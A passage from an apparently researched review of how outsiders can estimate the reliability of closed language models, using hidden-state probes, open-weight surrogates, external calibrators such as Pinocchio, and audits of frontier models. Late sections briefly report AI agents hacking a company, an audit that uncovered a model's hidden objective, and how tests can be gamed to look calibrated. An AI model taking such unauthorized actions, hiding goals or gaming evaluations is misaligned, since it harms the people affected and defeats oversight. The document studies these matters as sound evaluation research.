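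Bulut tested this on public data containing 256 solutions to each of 128 mathematics problems, sampled from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. A probe on the hidden states after four tokens of reasoning scored 0.849 across problems but 0.496 when comparing solutions to the same problem. The probe's output reflected which problems were hard, but not measurably whether a particular attempt would succeed.

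Such a probe is still useful, because a user wants to know which questions are hard. It remains unclear whether an outsider could do the same, because a question can be hard for one model and easy for another. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) measures difficulty for people separately from difficulty for the model. Linear probes on the same hidden states, recorded before any answer, recovered how hard people find a problem with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but the model's own success rate with only 0.40 to 0.64. Almost anyone can get at difficulty for people, since *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found it in the hidden states of many open models. An outsider would miss the difficulty specific to the target model, which probes also recover less well.

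### Recall and truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mostly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. A model with nothing stored about an obscure person's birthplace may produce a plausible city. It may also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because the two names often appear together in its training data. This second error comes from the same recall process as a correct answer.

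To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the model's attention from the subject's name to the last token and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. They then trained detectors to tell each kind from correct answers. For Llama 3 8B the AUROCs were:

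| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views, which require no access to any model, scored within 0.06 of the probe on unassociated errors. On associated errors, the probe scored about 0.20 higher than page views, but its score of 0.69 is too low to rely on. White-box access would so help most with errors that even a probe detects poorly. Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's mistakes in this dataset and were concentrated on well-known subjects, which people probably ask about more often.

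The definition exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because it counts errors as associated only if they resemble correct answers in one respect. But Cheang and colleagues found that associated errors and correct answers also overlapped in measurements not used for the labeling, such as the positions of their hidden states in the last layers.

This argument is compatible with the small factual gap that Ashuach and colleagues found. Models differ in which facts they can recall, so one model's hidden states can hold a signal of recall that another's lack, even if that signal doesn't track truth. It would help with questions the target has no information about but fail where the target is confidently wrong.

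### What the answer and its hidden states add

The probes of Ashuach and colleagues used only the question. A probe on the finished answer could pick up more information that other models lack, but another model can read the answer too, so the probe should be compared with a model that reads the same text well.

Hidden states look more valuable when a probe on them is compared with a weak text classifier. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on the first step of a model's reasoning scored 0.197 higher than a classifier that used word frequencies in the same step. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tried stronger text classifiers on the first 48 tokens of a 2.6-billion-parameter model's reasoning about logic questions, before it had stated an answer. The probe scored 0.758 and a word-frequency classifier 0.641,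 but a small language model fine-tuned on the text reached 0.770. On a second set of questions, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question, so that question difficulty could not explain the results. The probe scored 0.740 and the fine-tuned model 0.719, a difference well within the margin of error. A second fine-tuned model did clearly worse than the probe, so matching the probe from text alone depends on choosing a good model to read it.

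Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, gave their baseline the question, the answer, token scores, stated confidence and agreement among samples, but no hidden states. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, adding Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.039. When the models had to produce identifiers for security weaknesses, the gain was only about 0.004, but the baseline was already almost perfect. Few outsiders have all the signals in that baseline, so for some of them the gap in AUROC compared with full white-box access would be larger than 0.039.

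Model size limits all of this evidence. Ashuach and colleagues compared probes only on models of up to 32 billion parameters, and Xiao and colleagues' comparison at 70 billion used no probes. At 32 billion, the self-probe kept a small advantage on disagreements in TriviaQA and HotpotQA but had none on Mintaka or in mathematics. Frontier models might agree with one another more often, which would make external probes look better on average. They might also know different things from any open model, in which case an external probe would miss more of their errors.

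## Open-weight surrogates and external calibrators tested on closed models

Someone who gets only text from a closed model can still run a second model on that text. The second model can be a surrogate, an open-weight model whose probabilities or hidden states stand in for the ones the provider withholds. It can also be an external calibrator, which learns from graded answers to predict whether a new answer is right.

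To use a surrogate, one sends a question to the closed model, keeps the answer, and runs the question, with or without the answer, through the open model. The confidence score comes from the open model, such as the probability it gives to a token or the output of a probe on its hidden states. To build a calibrator, one collects the closed model's answers to questions with known solutions, grades them, and trains a model to predict the grade from the text. The calibrator can then score answers to questions without known solutions. The two approaches overlap, because a probe on a surrogate's hidden states is also trained on graded answers.

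### Llama 2's confidence, attached to GPT-4's answers

The surrogate approach goes back to Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*. They gave the same multiple-choice questions separately to GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, then paired GPT-4's answer with the probability Llama assigned to its own answer. If GPT-4 chose B and Llama chose C with a probability of 90%, the method gave B a confidence of 90%. This can work only if the same questions are hard for both models.

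Their main measure, which they call AUC, is different from AUROC. It is the average accuracy of the answers a user keeps, taken over every possible cutoff:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \int_0^1 A(c)\,dc$$

where $A(c)$ is the accuracy on the share $c$ of answers with the highest confidence. Suppose a score ranks four answers and the grades, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right. The accuracy of the top one, two, three and four answers is 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.75, which averages 0.85. Random scores would give 0.75, the model's plain accuracy. GPT-4 answered 73.5% of the questions correctly, so its AUC starts at 73.5%, and a perfect ranking would reach only about 96%.

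These are the averages over 12 datasets:

| Confidence signal for GPT-4's answers | AUC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.5% | 0.50 |
| Verbalized confidence | 80.5% | 0.650 |
| Llama 2's probability | 82.1% | 0.657 |
| Weighted mix of the two | 83.4% | 0.699 |
| Verbalized confidence from five samples | 82.8% | 0.719 |
| Mix of that and Llama 2's probability | 84.6% | 0.741 |

By AUROC, the Llama surrogate alone was hardly better than GPT-4's verbalized confidence. Mixing the two did better because GPT-4 stated a confidence of exactly 0.9 for half the questions, and Llama's probabilities could rank those answers. Giving Llama a weight of only 0.1%, which does little more than break ties, achieved 86% of the mix's gain in AUC. The best result in the table also required five GPT-4 samples per question.

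Llama's probabilities became less useful as the target improved. Their AUROC was 0.738 for Llama's own answers, 0.708 for GPT-3.5's, 0.671 for an early Claude's, and 0.657 for GPT-4's. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the surrogate scored below 0.55, while GPT-4's verbalized confidence scored 0.665. Shrivastava and colleagues found that a surrogate worked better when its right and wrong answers matched the target's more closely. This match, measured as a correlation with GPT-4, was 0.39 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.19 for the 13-billion-parameter one. These models are now old, but anyone who pairs today's frontier models with a much weaker open one would face the same problem.

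### Probes on a surrogate's hidden states

A surrogate's hidden states can be more useful than its probabilities, because a probe can learn which states tend to accompany the target model's errors. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, ran each question through a small open model and trained a lightweight probe on the resulting hidden-state vector to predict whether a stronger black-box model would answer correctly. They tested fifteen open models and two stronger models on six benchmarks. With vectors from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the probe's AUROC was 0.834 on TriviaQA and 0.643 on MMLU. Using the probe's scores to decide which questions the stronger model should answer raised its accuracy by up to 17.9%.

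Larger surrogates were not reliably better. Size mattered less than how well the surrogate's vectors fitted the target's pattern of right and wrong answers. The signal was weaker on reasoning-heavy benchmarks such as SuperGPQA, and probes trained on one dataset did poorly on others. An abstract for a 2024 workshop version, *Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction*, claimed "high accuracy" and mentioned none of these limits. The 2026 study recommends the probes only for questions like those in their training data.

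These probes use only the question, but a surrogate can also process the answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes to detect invented names, dates and citations in answers several paragraphs long. The probe scores the hidden state of every token, and each name or date gets the highest score among its tokens. In "born in 2002", the first tokens might score 0.1 and the last digits 0.8, so the whole phrase scores 0.8. To create the training labels, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name or date and marked whether it was supported. A person checked 50 of these labels and agreed with 84% of them.

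Obeso and colleagues trained such a detector on each of five open models, using that model's own answers, then tested it on answers from the other four. The detectors also included LoRA adapters, which are small added matrices. A detector's AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on another model's answers than on those of the model it was trained on. They conclude that the detectors mostly pick up signs of factual error that don't depend on which model wrote the text. This agrees with the near-zero advantage of self-probes on full test sets in the previous section and extends that result from short answers to long ones.

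Training labels also transferred between models. A detector on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model did about as well when trained with Llama's annotated answers as with Mistral's own. An outsider could therefore start from the annotated answers the researchers released instead of paying to annotate a closed model's text.

None of the five models was closed, though, and the results suggest that larger closed models may be harder to check. Every detector did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because that text included true facts that the detector's underlying model hadn't learned. Detectors built on larger models did better, so an outsider would want the largest surrogate they can run. Even on long answers from the models they were built on, the best detectors caught only about 70% of invented details at a 10% false-alarm rate on genuine ones.

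### Agreement on the answer, disagreement on the reasons

A surrogate that predicts a closed model's errors need not work the way the closed model does. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured the difference on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question they computed the log-odds,

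$$\ell = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false})$$

which requires only two logprobs. The sign of $\ell$ gives the model's answer and its size gives the model's confidence. Then they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much $\ell$ changed. If $\ell$ is 3.0 with the full passage and 0.5 without the second sentence, that sentence contributed 2.5.

For the median pair of models, $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's explains, was 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the sentence contributions. The second figure fell to 0.168 when single words were deleted. Models often agreed on the answer while relying on different parts of the text.

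The 0.718 overstates how well one model's confidence tracks another's. If one model's log-odds are 4, 4, 6 and 6 on four questions whose answer is "true", and another's are 4, 6, 4 and 6, their confidence levels are uncorrelated. Adding four "false" questions with the same numbers made negative raises $r^2$ to 0.92 over all eight, because both models' log-odds are positive when the answer is "true" and negative when it is "false".

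When Chlenski and colleagues compared only questions with the same correct answer, the median $r^2$ for the log-odds fell to 0.498 for "true" and 0.407 for "false", close to the figures for sentence contributions. Among questions that both models got right, it fell to about 0.2, while agreement on sentence contributions rose above 0.5. Some of that drop occurs because restricting the data to a narrower range lowers $r^2$ by itself. Still, 0.2 is weak support for using an open model's confidence to estimate a closed model's.

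Two versions of the abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* differ on this point. The one on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, concludes that agreement on answers "substantially overstates" agreement in behavior. The other says only that agreement on answers is higher than agreement in behavior, and that the gap narrows or reverses once the correct answer is held fixed.

Models with similar attention patterns didn't necessarily answer for similar reasons either. Average attention to the parts of the prompt was similar across open models ($r^2$ = 0.904), but one model's attention explained almost none of another's sentence contributions ($r^2$ = 0.002). Nobody can make the attention comparison for a closed model. An auditor who found the same attention pattern in ten open models would therefore have little basis for a claim about what drives GPT-4o's answers.

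Surrogates did better in cases that can be identified in advance. When a single sentence strongly supported the answer of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, that sentence was also the most influential one for GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% in other cases and 29% by chance. Selecting the questions on which Qwen was most confident did not help. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2026) also first checks whether a cheap model matches an expensive one on the type of input being explained. After this check, the cheap model's explanations were over 90% faithful at 9.5% of the cost.

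Checks of this kind require some signal from the target model. Chlenski and colleagues excluded Claude and GPT-5 because those models return no logprobs. Their log-odds also reflect only one direction in the last hidden state, so even a perfect match would provide little information about the thousands of other dimensions or the earlier layers.

### APRICOT, a calibrator for one model

An external calibrator doesn't require two models to resemble each other, because it learns from the closed model's own past answers. Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) introduced one called APRICOT in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*. It fine-tunes DeBERTa, a small language model, to read a question and the closed model's answer and output a confidence.

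The method groups questions with similar sentence embeddings, computes the share that the target model answered correctly in each group, and trains the calibrator to predict that share rather than each answer's grade. If the target model got four of five questions about rivers right, the calibrator is trained to predict 0.8 for all five. On GPT-3.5's answers to TriviaQA, this gave an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for a calibrator trained on individual grades. On CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages, both versions scored 0.81.

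Output probabilities scored 0.69 and 0.70 on the two datasets, and verbalized confidence scored at most 0.63 and 0.54. The calibrator did better than output probabilities, which come from inside the model, though only slightly on TriviaQA. It also performed fairly well when Ulmer and colleagues removed the answer from its input, so it had partly learned which kinds of question GPT-3.5 got wrong. They trained a separate calibrator for each target model and dataset, each on about 12,000 questions.

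### Pinocchio, one calibrator for many models

Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, trained a single calibrator on seven models: Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi 3, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and a large Qwen3.5. To collect enough errors, they chose 20 benchmarks, eleven of them with images, on which strong models mostly score between 20% and 80%. This gave 32,419 graded answers for training. The training and test sets had no questions in common.

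The calibrator is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA adapters. Its prompt contains the name of the benchmark, the name of the model that answered, the question, the first 800 characters of the answer, and then "Is the answer correct? (i) No (ii) Yes". The score is the probability of "yes" from a softmax over the logits of these two options alone. With logits of 1.2 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no", the estimated chance that the answer is right is 69%. One pass takes about a tenth of a second on a single GPU. Training took two to three hours on four GPUs. A text-only version with 0.8 billion parameters ranked answers about as well.

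The main comparison used 1,953 test answers from the three weaker models in the training set:

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.610 | 0.299 |
| Length of the answer | 0.566 | 0.028 |
| Verbalized confidence and length, fitted to grades | 0.649 | 0.021 |
| GPT-5-mini as a judge | 0.532 | 0.110 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.107 |

On the four stronger models, Pinocchio scored 0.856, so the result doesn't depend on easy targets. But its 0.21 lead over the best baseline comes partly from mixing 20 benchmarks of very different difficulty. The models answered 88% of the questions correctly on one benchmark and 17% on another. The accuracies that Hayes and colleagues report imply that ranking answers only by their benchmark would give an AUROC of about 0.75, higher than every baseline in the table. Pinocchio has access to this information because its prompt includes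 the benchmark's name.

Within single benchmarks, Pinocchio's AUROC averaged 0.793, ranging from 0.557 on the image questions of Humanity's Last Exam to 0.958 on LiveBench, a mix of mathematics, coding and reasoning. Without the names of the benchmark and the model, its overall score fell from 0.863 to 0.813. A hospital's questions do not come from a named benchmark, so 0.813 is a better guide to the score it could expect, provided its questions vary as much in difficulty as the benchmarks do.

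That caution applies to the paper's healthcare example, which pools chemistry, science and general-knowledge questions and has a reported score of 0.898. On the main test set, scores were no higher than 0.773 on any of the five benchmarks in that pool, and the score on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, was 0.653. On GPQA and two other professional or scientific benchmarks, Pinocchio rated 17–22% of the wrong answers as more than 80% likely to be right.

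Pinocchio's scores reflect the answer as well as the difficulty of the question. On 397 questions that some of its source models got right and others got wrong, it ranked right answers above wrong answers to the same question with an AUROC of 0.726. A score based on the question alone would get 0.5. With only the answer as input, Pinocchio still reached 0.805 over the whole test set. Adding or removing phrases such as "I think" changed the AUROC by less than 0.02, so hedging alone does not explain its performance. However, some wrong answers were easy to identify because the researchers kept refusals and empty answers in the data and graded them as wrong.

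### Results on models outside the training set

Hayes and colleagues then applied Pinocchio, with no further training, to thirteen models it had not seen. The average AUROC was 0.814. Five of the thirteen were closed:

| Closed model | Pinocchio | Length of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.804 | 0.633 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.783 | 0.671 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.807 | 0.669 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.863 | 0.580 |
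| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.832 | 0.583 |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which returns no logprobs, after the calibrator was finished, so this test is close to the situation an outsider faces with each new model. The calibrator did much better on unseen models when its training set was more varied. With answers from only the four strongest source models, its average on eleven of the unseen models was 0.649. Adding answers from GPT-5-mini raised the average to 0.778, and adding the last two models raised it to 0.814. Most of those eleven models were weaker than the four strongest sources and made different kinds of mistakes.

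Generalizing to new subject matter was harder than generalizing to new models. Leaving five benchmarks at a time out of training made almost no difference (0.875 on the excluded benchmarks and 0.877 on the others), but the remaining benchmarks covered similar subjects. Leaving out whole domains made ranking worse. Zhu and colleagues' probes had the same weakness, as did the lie detectors and generalized correctness models in earlier sections.

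Hayes and colleagues did not compare Pinocchio with a hidden-state probe. Nobody outside OpenAI can run that comparison on GPT-6 Astra, but it was possible on the open models, where they compared the calibrator only with sampling methods, token probabilities and verbalized confidence. Their results show that an outsider can do far better than asking the model how sure it is. They don't show how much better a developer could do with a probe trained on the same number of grades.

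### Why a stand-in's semantic entropy failed

One of Pinocchio's baselines used a surrogate model's semantic entropy to judge the target model's answers. For each text question, Hayes and colleagues sampled five answers from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen and computed their semantic entropy. The AUROC was 0.467, slightly worse than guessing.

Using Qwen as a stand-in for GPT-5.2 can't be the main cause of the poor result, because semantic entropy did no better when it was computed from the model being judged. A stand-in's entropy can mislead, since Qwen may vary its answer to a question that is easy for GPT-5.2, or repeat one answer to a question that GPT-5.2 gets wrong. But when the researchers sampled Llama 3.1 8B to judge its own answers to 700 hard questions, semantic entropy scored 0.476 with ten samples per question and 0.477 with forty. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figure was 0.489.

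Hayes and colleagues propose two causes, both related to hard questions with long answers. A model may repeat the same mistaken reasoning in every sample, which gives an entropy near zero for a wrong answer. The grouping step can also fail, because it relies on a language model trained to compare pairs of short sentences, which may not recognize that two solutions several paragraphs long are equivalent. If it puts every sample in a separate group, the entropy is at its maximum regardless of the answering model's confidence.

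The results fit this account. The same code scored 0.740 on TriviaQA, where answers are short, and on the hard questions it did best on competition mathematics, where answers are often a single number. The scores for individual hard benchmarks are very uncertain because Llama got only two to six of 100 questions right on some of them. On the full set of 700 questions, Llama's average token probability scored 0.413, even worse than semantic entropy, so access to logprobs would not have helped an outsider here. Pinocchio scored 0.811 on the same answers.

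### Repairing the probabilities with 100 grades

A calibrator can rank a new model's answers well and still give misleading probabilities. On four unseen open models, Pinocchio's AUROC was about 0.81, but its expected calibration error was 0.259, an average gap of about 26 percentage points between its scores and the models' actual accuracy. If a user sent out every answer that scored above 0.9, far more than 10% of them could be wrong.

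Hayes and colleagues fixed this by grading 100 of the new model's answers and fitting a correction curve. They tried Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. For example, if four answers have scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 and grades of 0, 1, 0 and 1, the middle two grades are out of order. Isotonic regression replaces both with their average, so the corrected values are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

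| Unseen model | AUROC | ECE before | ECE after Platt scaling | ECE after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.828 | 0.213 | 0.080 | 0.059 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.801 | 0.282 | 0.078 | 0.055 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.825 | 0.296 | 0.066 | 0.052 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 0.793 | 0.251 | 0.081 | 0.062 |

A small number of grades is enough because the calibrator already ranks the answers, and the correction only has to fit a two-parameter curve that matches this ranking to the new model's error rate. The correction can't repair a bad ranking, and isotonic regression can slightly lower the AUROC by creating ties.

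The same repair worked on domains left out of training, where Platt scaling with about 100 grades cut the pooled error from 0.271 to 0.050. These figures are averages over many questions, and Shi and colleagues' results showed that a low pooled error can hide larger errors on single datasets. The hospital should grade 100 answers to its own questions, and it would need more to check each department or question type separately. The procedure doesn't require white-box access, but all four models in the table are open and fairly small, so the size of the gain for a closed frontier model is a guess.

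### An estimate of error is not a reading of uncertainty

Surrogates and calibrators estimate the chance that an answer is wrong, not how uncertain the closed model was when it wrote the answer. For example, Pesaranghader and Li (2026) point out in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* that entropy computed with a separate open model measures the open model's uncertainty about the text, and can be biased if the open and closed models differ in knowledge or style.

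The external calibrator Pinocchio computes its score from the question, the answer and a few labels, so "Paris" gets the same score whether the closed model gave it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. A calibrator can learn whether the model usually answers such questions correctly, but it can't measure how close the model came to giving a different answer in any single case.

A user who only wants to know whether to trust an answer may not mind that the estimate is external. An external estimate can be better than the model's own, because a model can be certain and wrong. In tests by Hayes and colleagues, the target stated 100% confidence in many answers that Pinocchio gave less than a 1% chance of being right, and all of those answers were wrong. A surrogate with different knowledge could catch an error that leaves no trace in the target's hidden states. It could also reject a correct answer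 because it lacks a fact that the target has. That risk is greatest on questions where the two models disagree, and Ashuach and colleagues tested those questions separately.

The distinction matters more for claims about the model itself, such as that it conceals doubts or that its stated confidence reflects what it computes. If Pinocchio gives a low score to an answer that the model stated with 100% confidence, that is evidence that the model is overconfident, but not that it had any internal sign of the error and failed to report it.

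### Keeping up with a changing model

When a provider updates a closed model, a calibrator is in some ways easier to maintain than a hidden-state probe, whose coefficients may no longer fit. The calibrator's inputs keep the same form because it takes text and the outsider controls both it and any surrogate. However, its record of the model's errors goes out of date. If the new version is better at organic chemistry, the calibrator will still assign low confidence to its chemistry answers until someone supplies new grades.

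Pinocchio's results suggest that rankings hold up under many such changes. In one test, the researchers trained on two models and tested on a third. When they trained on GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5, the AUROC on GPT-5.2 was only 0.017 lower than when they trained on all three. When they trained on the two GPT models, the AUROC on Qwen3.5 was 0.088 lower. Three models are too few to be sure that the larger drop occurred because Qwen3.5 had no relative in the training set, but a new version from the same developer is probably an easier case than a model from a new developer.

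For a new or changed API, Hayes and colleagues recommend first testing the existing calibrator on a sample of graded answers from the intended use. If it still ranks answers well but its probabilities have shifted, only the correction curve needs refitting. If the ranking has also worsened, the calibrator itself needs further training on new grades, which costs much more.

The outsider also has to detect when the model has changed. Chauvin and colleagues' cheap test for silent updates needs logprobs, which the newest closed models mostly don't return, so the remaining option is to keep grading answers. A hundred graded answers are enough to fit a calibration curve but too few to detect a modest change. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% four times out of five, with the usual 5% rate of false alarms, takes about 1,100 graded answers from before the change and as many from after it.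 Asking the same questions each time reduces that number, because the comparison then depends only on the answers whose grades changed.

The choice of method also needs rechecking when the closed model changes. In the ARGUS benchmark, the ranking of uncertainty methods on an open model was almost no help in predicting their ranking on closed ones, and the rankings differed among closed models too. Users therefore have to retest a surrogate or calibrator that worked on last year's Claude on graded answers from this year's, and the provider decides how often the model changes.

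## What independent evaluators can and cannot check

An independent evaluator who sees only a closed model's text can measure how often the model is wrong and whether its stated confidence is accurate, but cannot check what the model computed before it answered.

| Reliability question | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| How often is the model wrong on this kind of question? | Text and graded answers |
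| When it states 90% confidence, is it right 90% of the time? | Text and graded answers |
| Does it give the same answer every time? | Text from repeated requests |
| Did its hidden states contain a sign of error that its answer left out? | Activations |
| Did post-training change that sign? | Activations from before and after post-training |
| Does the developer's internal monitor catch wrong answers? | The monitor's scores, plus activations to confirm where the scores come from |

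The text-only checks mostly require effort. An evaluator who grades 1,000 answers and finds 800 of them right can estimate the model's accuracy on such questions to within about 2.5 percentage points, at the 95% confidence level. The evaluator can also sort the same answers by stated confidence to check whether that confidence is calibrated, and ask each question ten times to measure how consistent the answers are.

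Testing for a hidden sign of error is harder. Suppose a model gives a wrong drug dose and states 95% confidence. An external calibrator, working from the question and the answer, puts the chance that the answer is correct at 90%, but a probe on the model's hidden states puts it at 30%. If the probe regularly scores wrong answers much lower than the calibrator does, and right answers about the same, the hidden states contain a warning that is missing from the text. An outsider without access to the hidden states can get the first two figures but not the probe's. The comparison with the calibrator is needed because, as Bulut's results showed, a probe may only be recognizing hard questions, which another model can often do too.

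Even that result would show only that the hidden state contained the information. To find out whether the model uses it, the evaluator would have to alter the hidden state along the probe's direction while the model runs, then see whether the stated confidence changes. This requires permission to modify activations as well as read them.

Post-training raises a similar question. Suppose an update lowers the AUROC of a model's stated confidence from 0.75 to 0.65. The update may have weakened the internal signal, or it may have changed only what the model reports. The text would look the same in both cases, but an evaluator could tell them apart by training a new probe on each version and checking whether its AUROC also fell. Testing the effect of post-training as a whole would require the base model, which developers of closed models rarely release. The GPT-4 calibration plots compare the model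 before and after post-training, but OpenAI made them itself, and they describe output probabilities, not hidden states.

A developer's internal monitor is the one item that an evaluator could largely check from scores alone. If a developer says that its probe catches 80% of wrong answers, an evaluator can collect 100 wrong answers and count how many the probe flags, which gives an estimate accurate to within about 8 percentage points. A model that is right 90% of the time has to answer about 1,000 questions to produce that many errors. The evaluator should also count how many right answers the probe flags, since a monitor that flagged everything would catch every error. The evaluator can't tell from the scores whether they come from the hidden states, or whether the developer runs the same monitor for its customers as it does for the audit.

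### The argument against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too limited for a rigorous audit, partly because auditors can test only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and the results depend on those guesses. For example, the error rate on exam questions may be a poor guide to the error rate on questions nurses ask at work.

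With black-box access, an auditor also cannot test a closed product's filters separately from its model, so a refusal to answer could come from either.

The most serious problem for a reliability audit is that a developer who knows the test can prepare for it. Casper and colleagues point out that such a developer could change the model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. For example, training a model to state lower confidence on familiar benchmark questions would improve its measured calibration on those questions but not its calibration elsewhere. An auditor can reduce this risk by writing new questions, but Hager and colleagues found that hard, unseen questions are expensive.

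Google took the opposite view in 2021 while lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but it is right for some purposes. Error rates and calibration are properties of a model's outputs, so grading more answers improves estimates of them more than access to activations would. The experiments on trade-offs between access, data and compute found the same for estimates of fairness gaps.

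Google's claim doesn't hold for questions about the model's internals. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team limited to the API did not. The successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the exercise doesn't show how much the weights or the activations contributed by themselves.

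Casper and colleagues base much of their case on attacks and dangerous capabilities, where a single missed failure can be serious. Uncertainty estimation is judged more on averages, and the measured benefit of using hidden states for it ranged from almost nothing to a lot, depending on the model. A black-box audit may therefore be good enough for a hospital that wants to know the model's error rate, but it can't support a claim such as "the model does not conceal doubt", however many questions the auditor asks.

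Casper and colleagues also recommend that auditors disclose what access they had and which methods they used. Readers need this because the same label can describe very different access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) classifies seeing a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, as grey-box access, while *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) classifies it as black-box access. An auditor who reports "grey-box access" may therefore have seen only extra text and no activations.

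### What access evaluators had at the start of 2026

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessment of frontier models as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. These evaluators rarely if ever received model internals, training data, the chain of thought, or even basic documentation of how the developer had trained and deployed the model. The most generous pilots in the survey offered API testing, some non-public documents, the chain of thought, versions of the model without its usual refusals, one staff interview, and private assurances from the company about specific claims. None of these would let an evaluator train a probe on the model's hidden states.

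Where published sources were unavailable, the survey relies on the direct experience and expertise of its more than 40 authors. Several work for organizations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research. They are well placed to know what access evaluators get, but they have an interest in getting more.

The developer chose which evaluators got access and could influence the timing and scope of their work and what they published. Evaluators relied on its goodwill for future access and sometimes for funding. An evaluator who asks for activations therefore depends on the voluntary cooperation of the company it is evaluating.

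Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute also had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. Fitting a linear probe takes minutes, but the evaluator first has to write or find suitable questions, grade the answers and work out which layer to use. A week might be enough for a team that brought its own graded question set, but it would leave little time to repeat a failed run or test the probe on unfamiliar kinds of question, where probes tend to fail.

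Evaluators also couldn't be sure which model they were testing. Brundage and colleagues report that providers updated models during evaluations, and that overloaded providers substituted weaker or compressed versions without notice. Such changes make the result of a text-based test less reliable and could stop a probe from working.

When evaluators could not check something themselves, they sometimes had to accept the developer's word. During one evaluation, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement is useful because the developer would be embarrassed if it were exposed as false, but outsiders cannot test it themselves.

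### Outside reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has published several reviews that show what access a leading evaluator could get from two large developers. The reviews concern sabotage, misalignment and the automation of AI research rather than whether a model's answers are right.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic shared the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, and METR's other non-public evidence came from internal documents, written answers and staff interviews. Brundage and colleagues consider the review one of the first audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels, and they describe that level as the peak of current practice. Under their framework, an auditor could rule out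 significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

In August 2026, after OpenAI agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days, OpenAI let outsiders investigate at its offices. Three people produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in six days. Goyal and colleagues note that the investigation was limited to seven questions agreed in advance and that the investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though METR wrote that, apart from redactions noted in its report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

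METR later set out what a thorough investigation of such an incident would require. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the list included running all the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff, and searching the training data for similar behavior. It did not include access to the models' hidden states, understandably, since investigators mainly need a record of the agents' actions to reconstruct what they did. An evaluator could therefore get everything on the list and still be unable to test an uncertainty probe, unless running the models included reading their hidden states.

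In their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes judged Anthropic's internal safeguards using only the internal version of the company's latest risk report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

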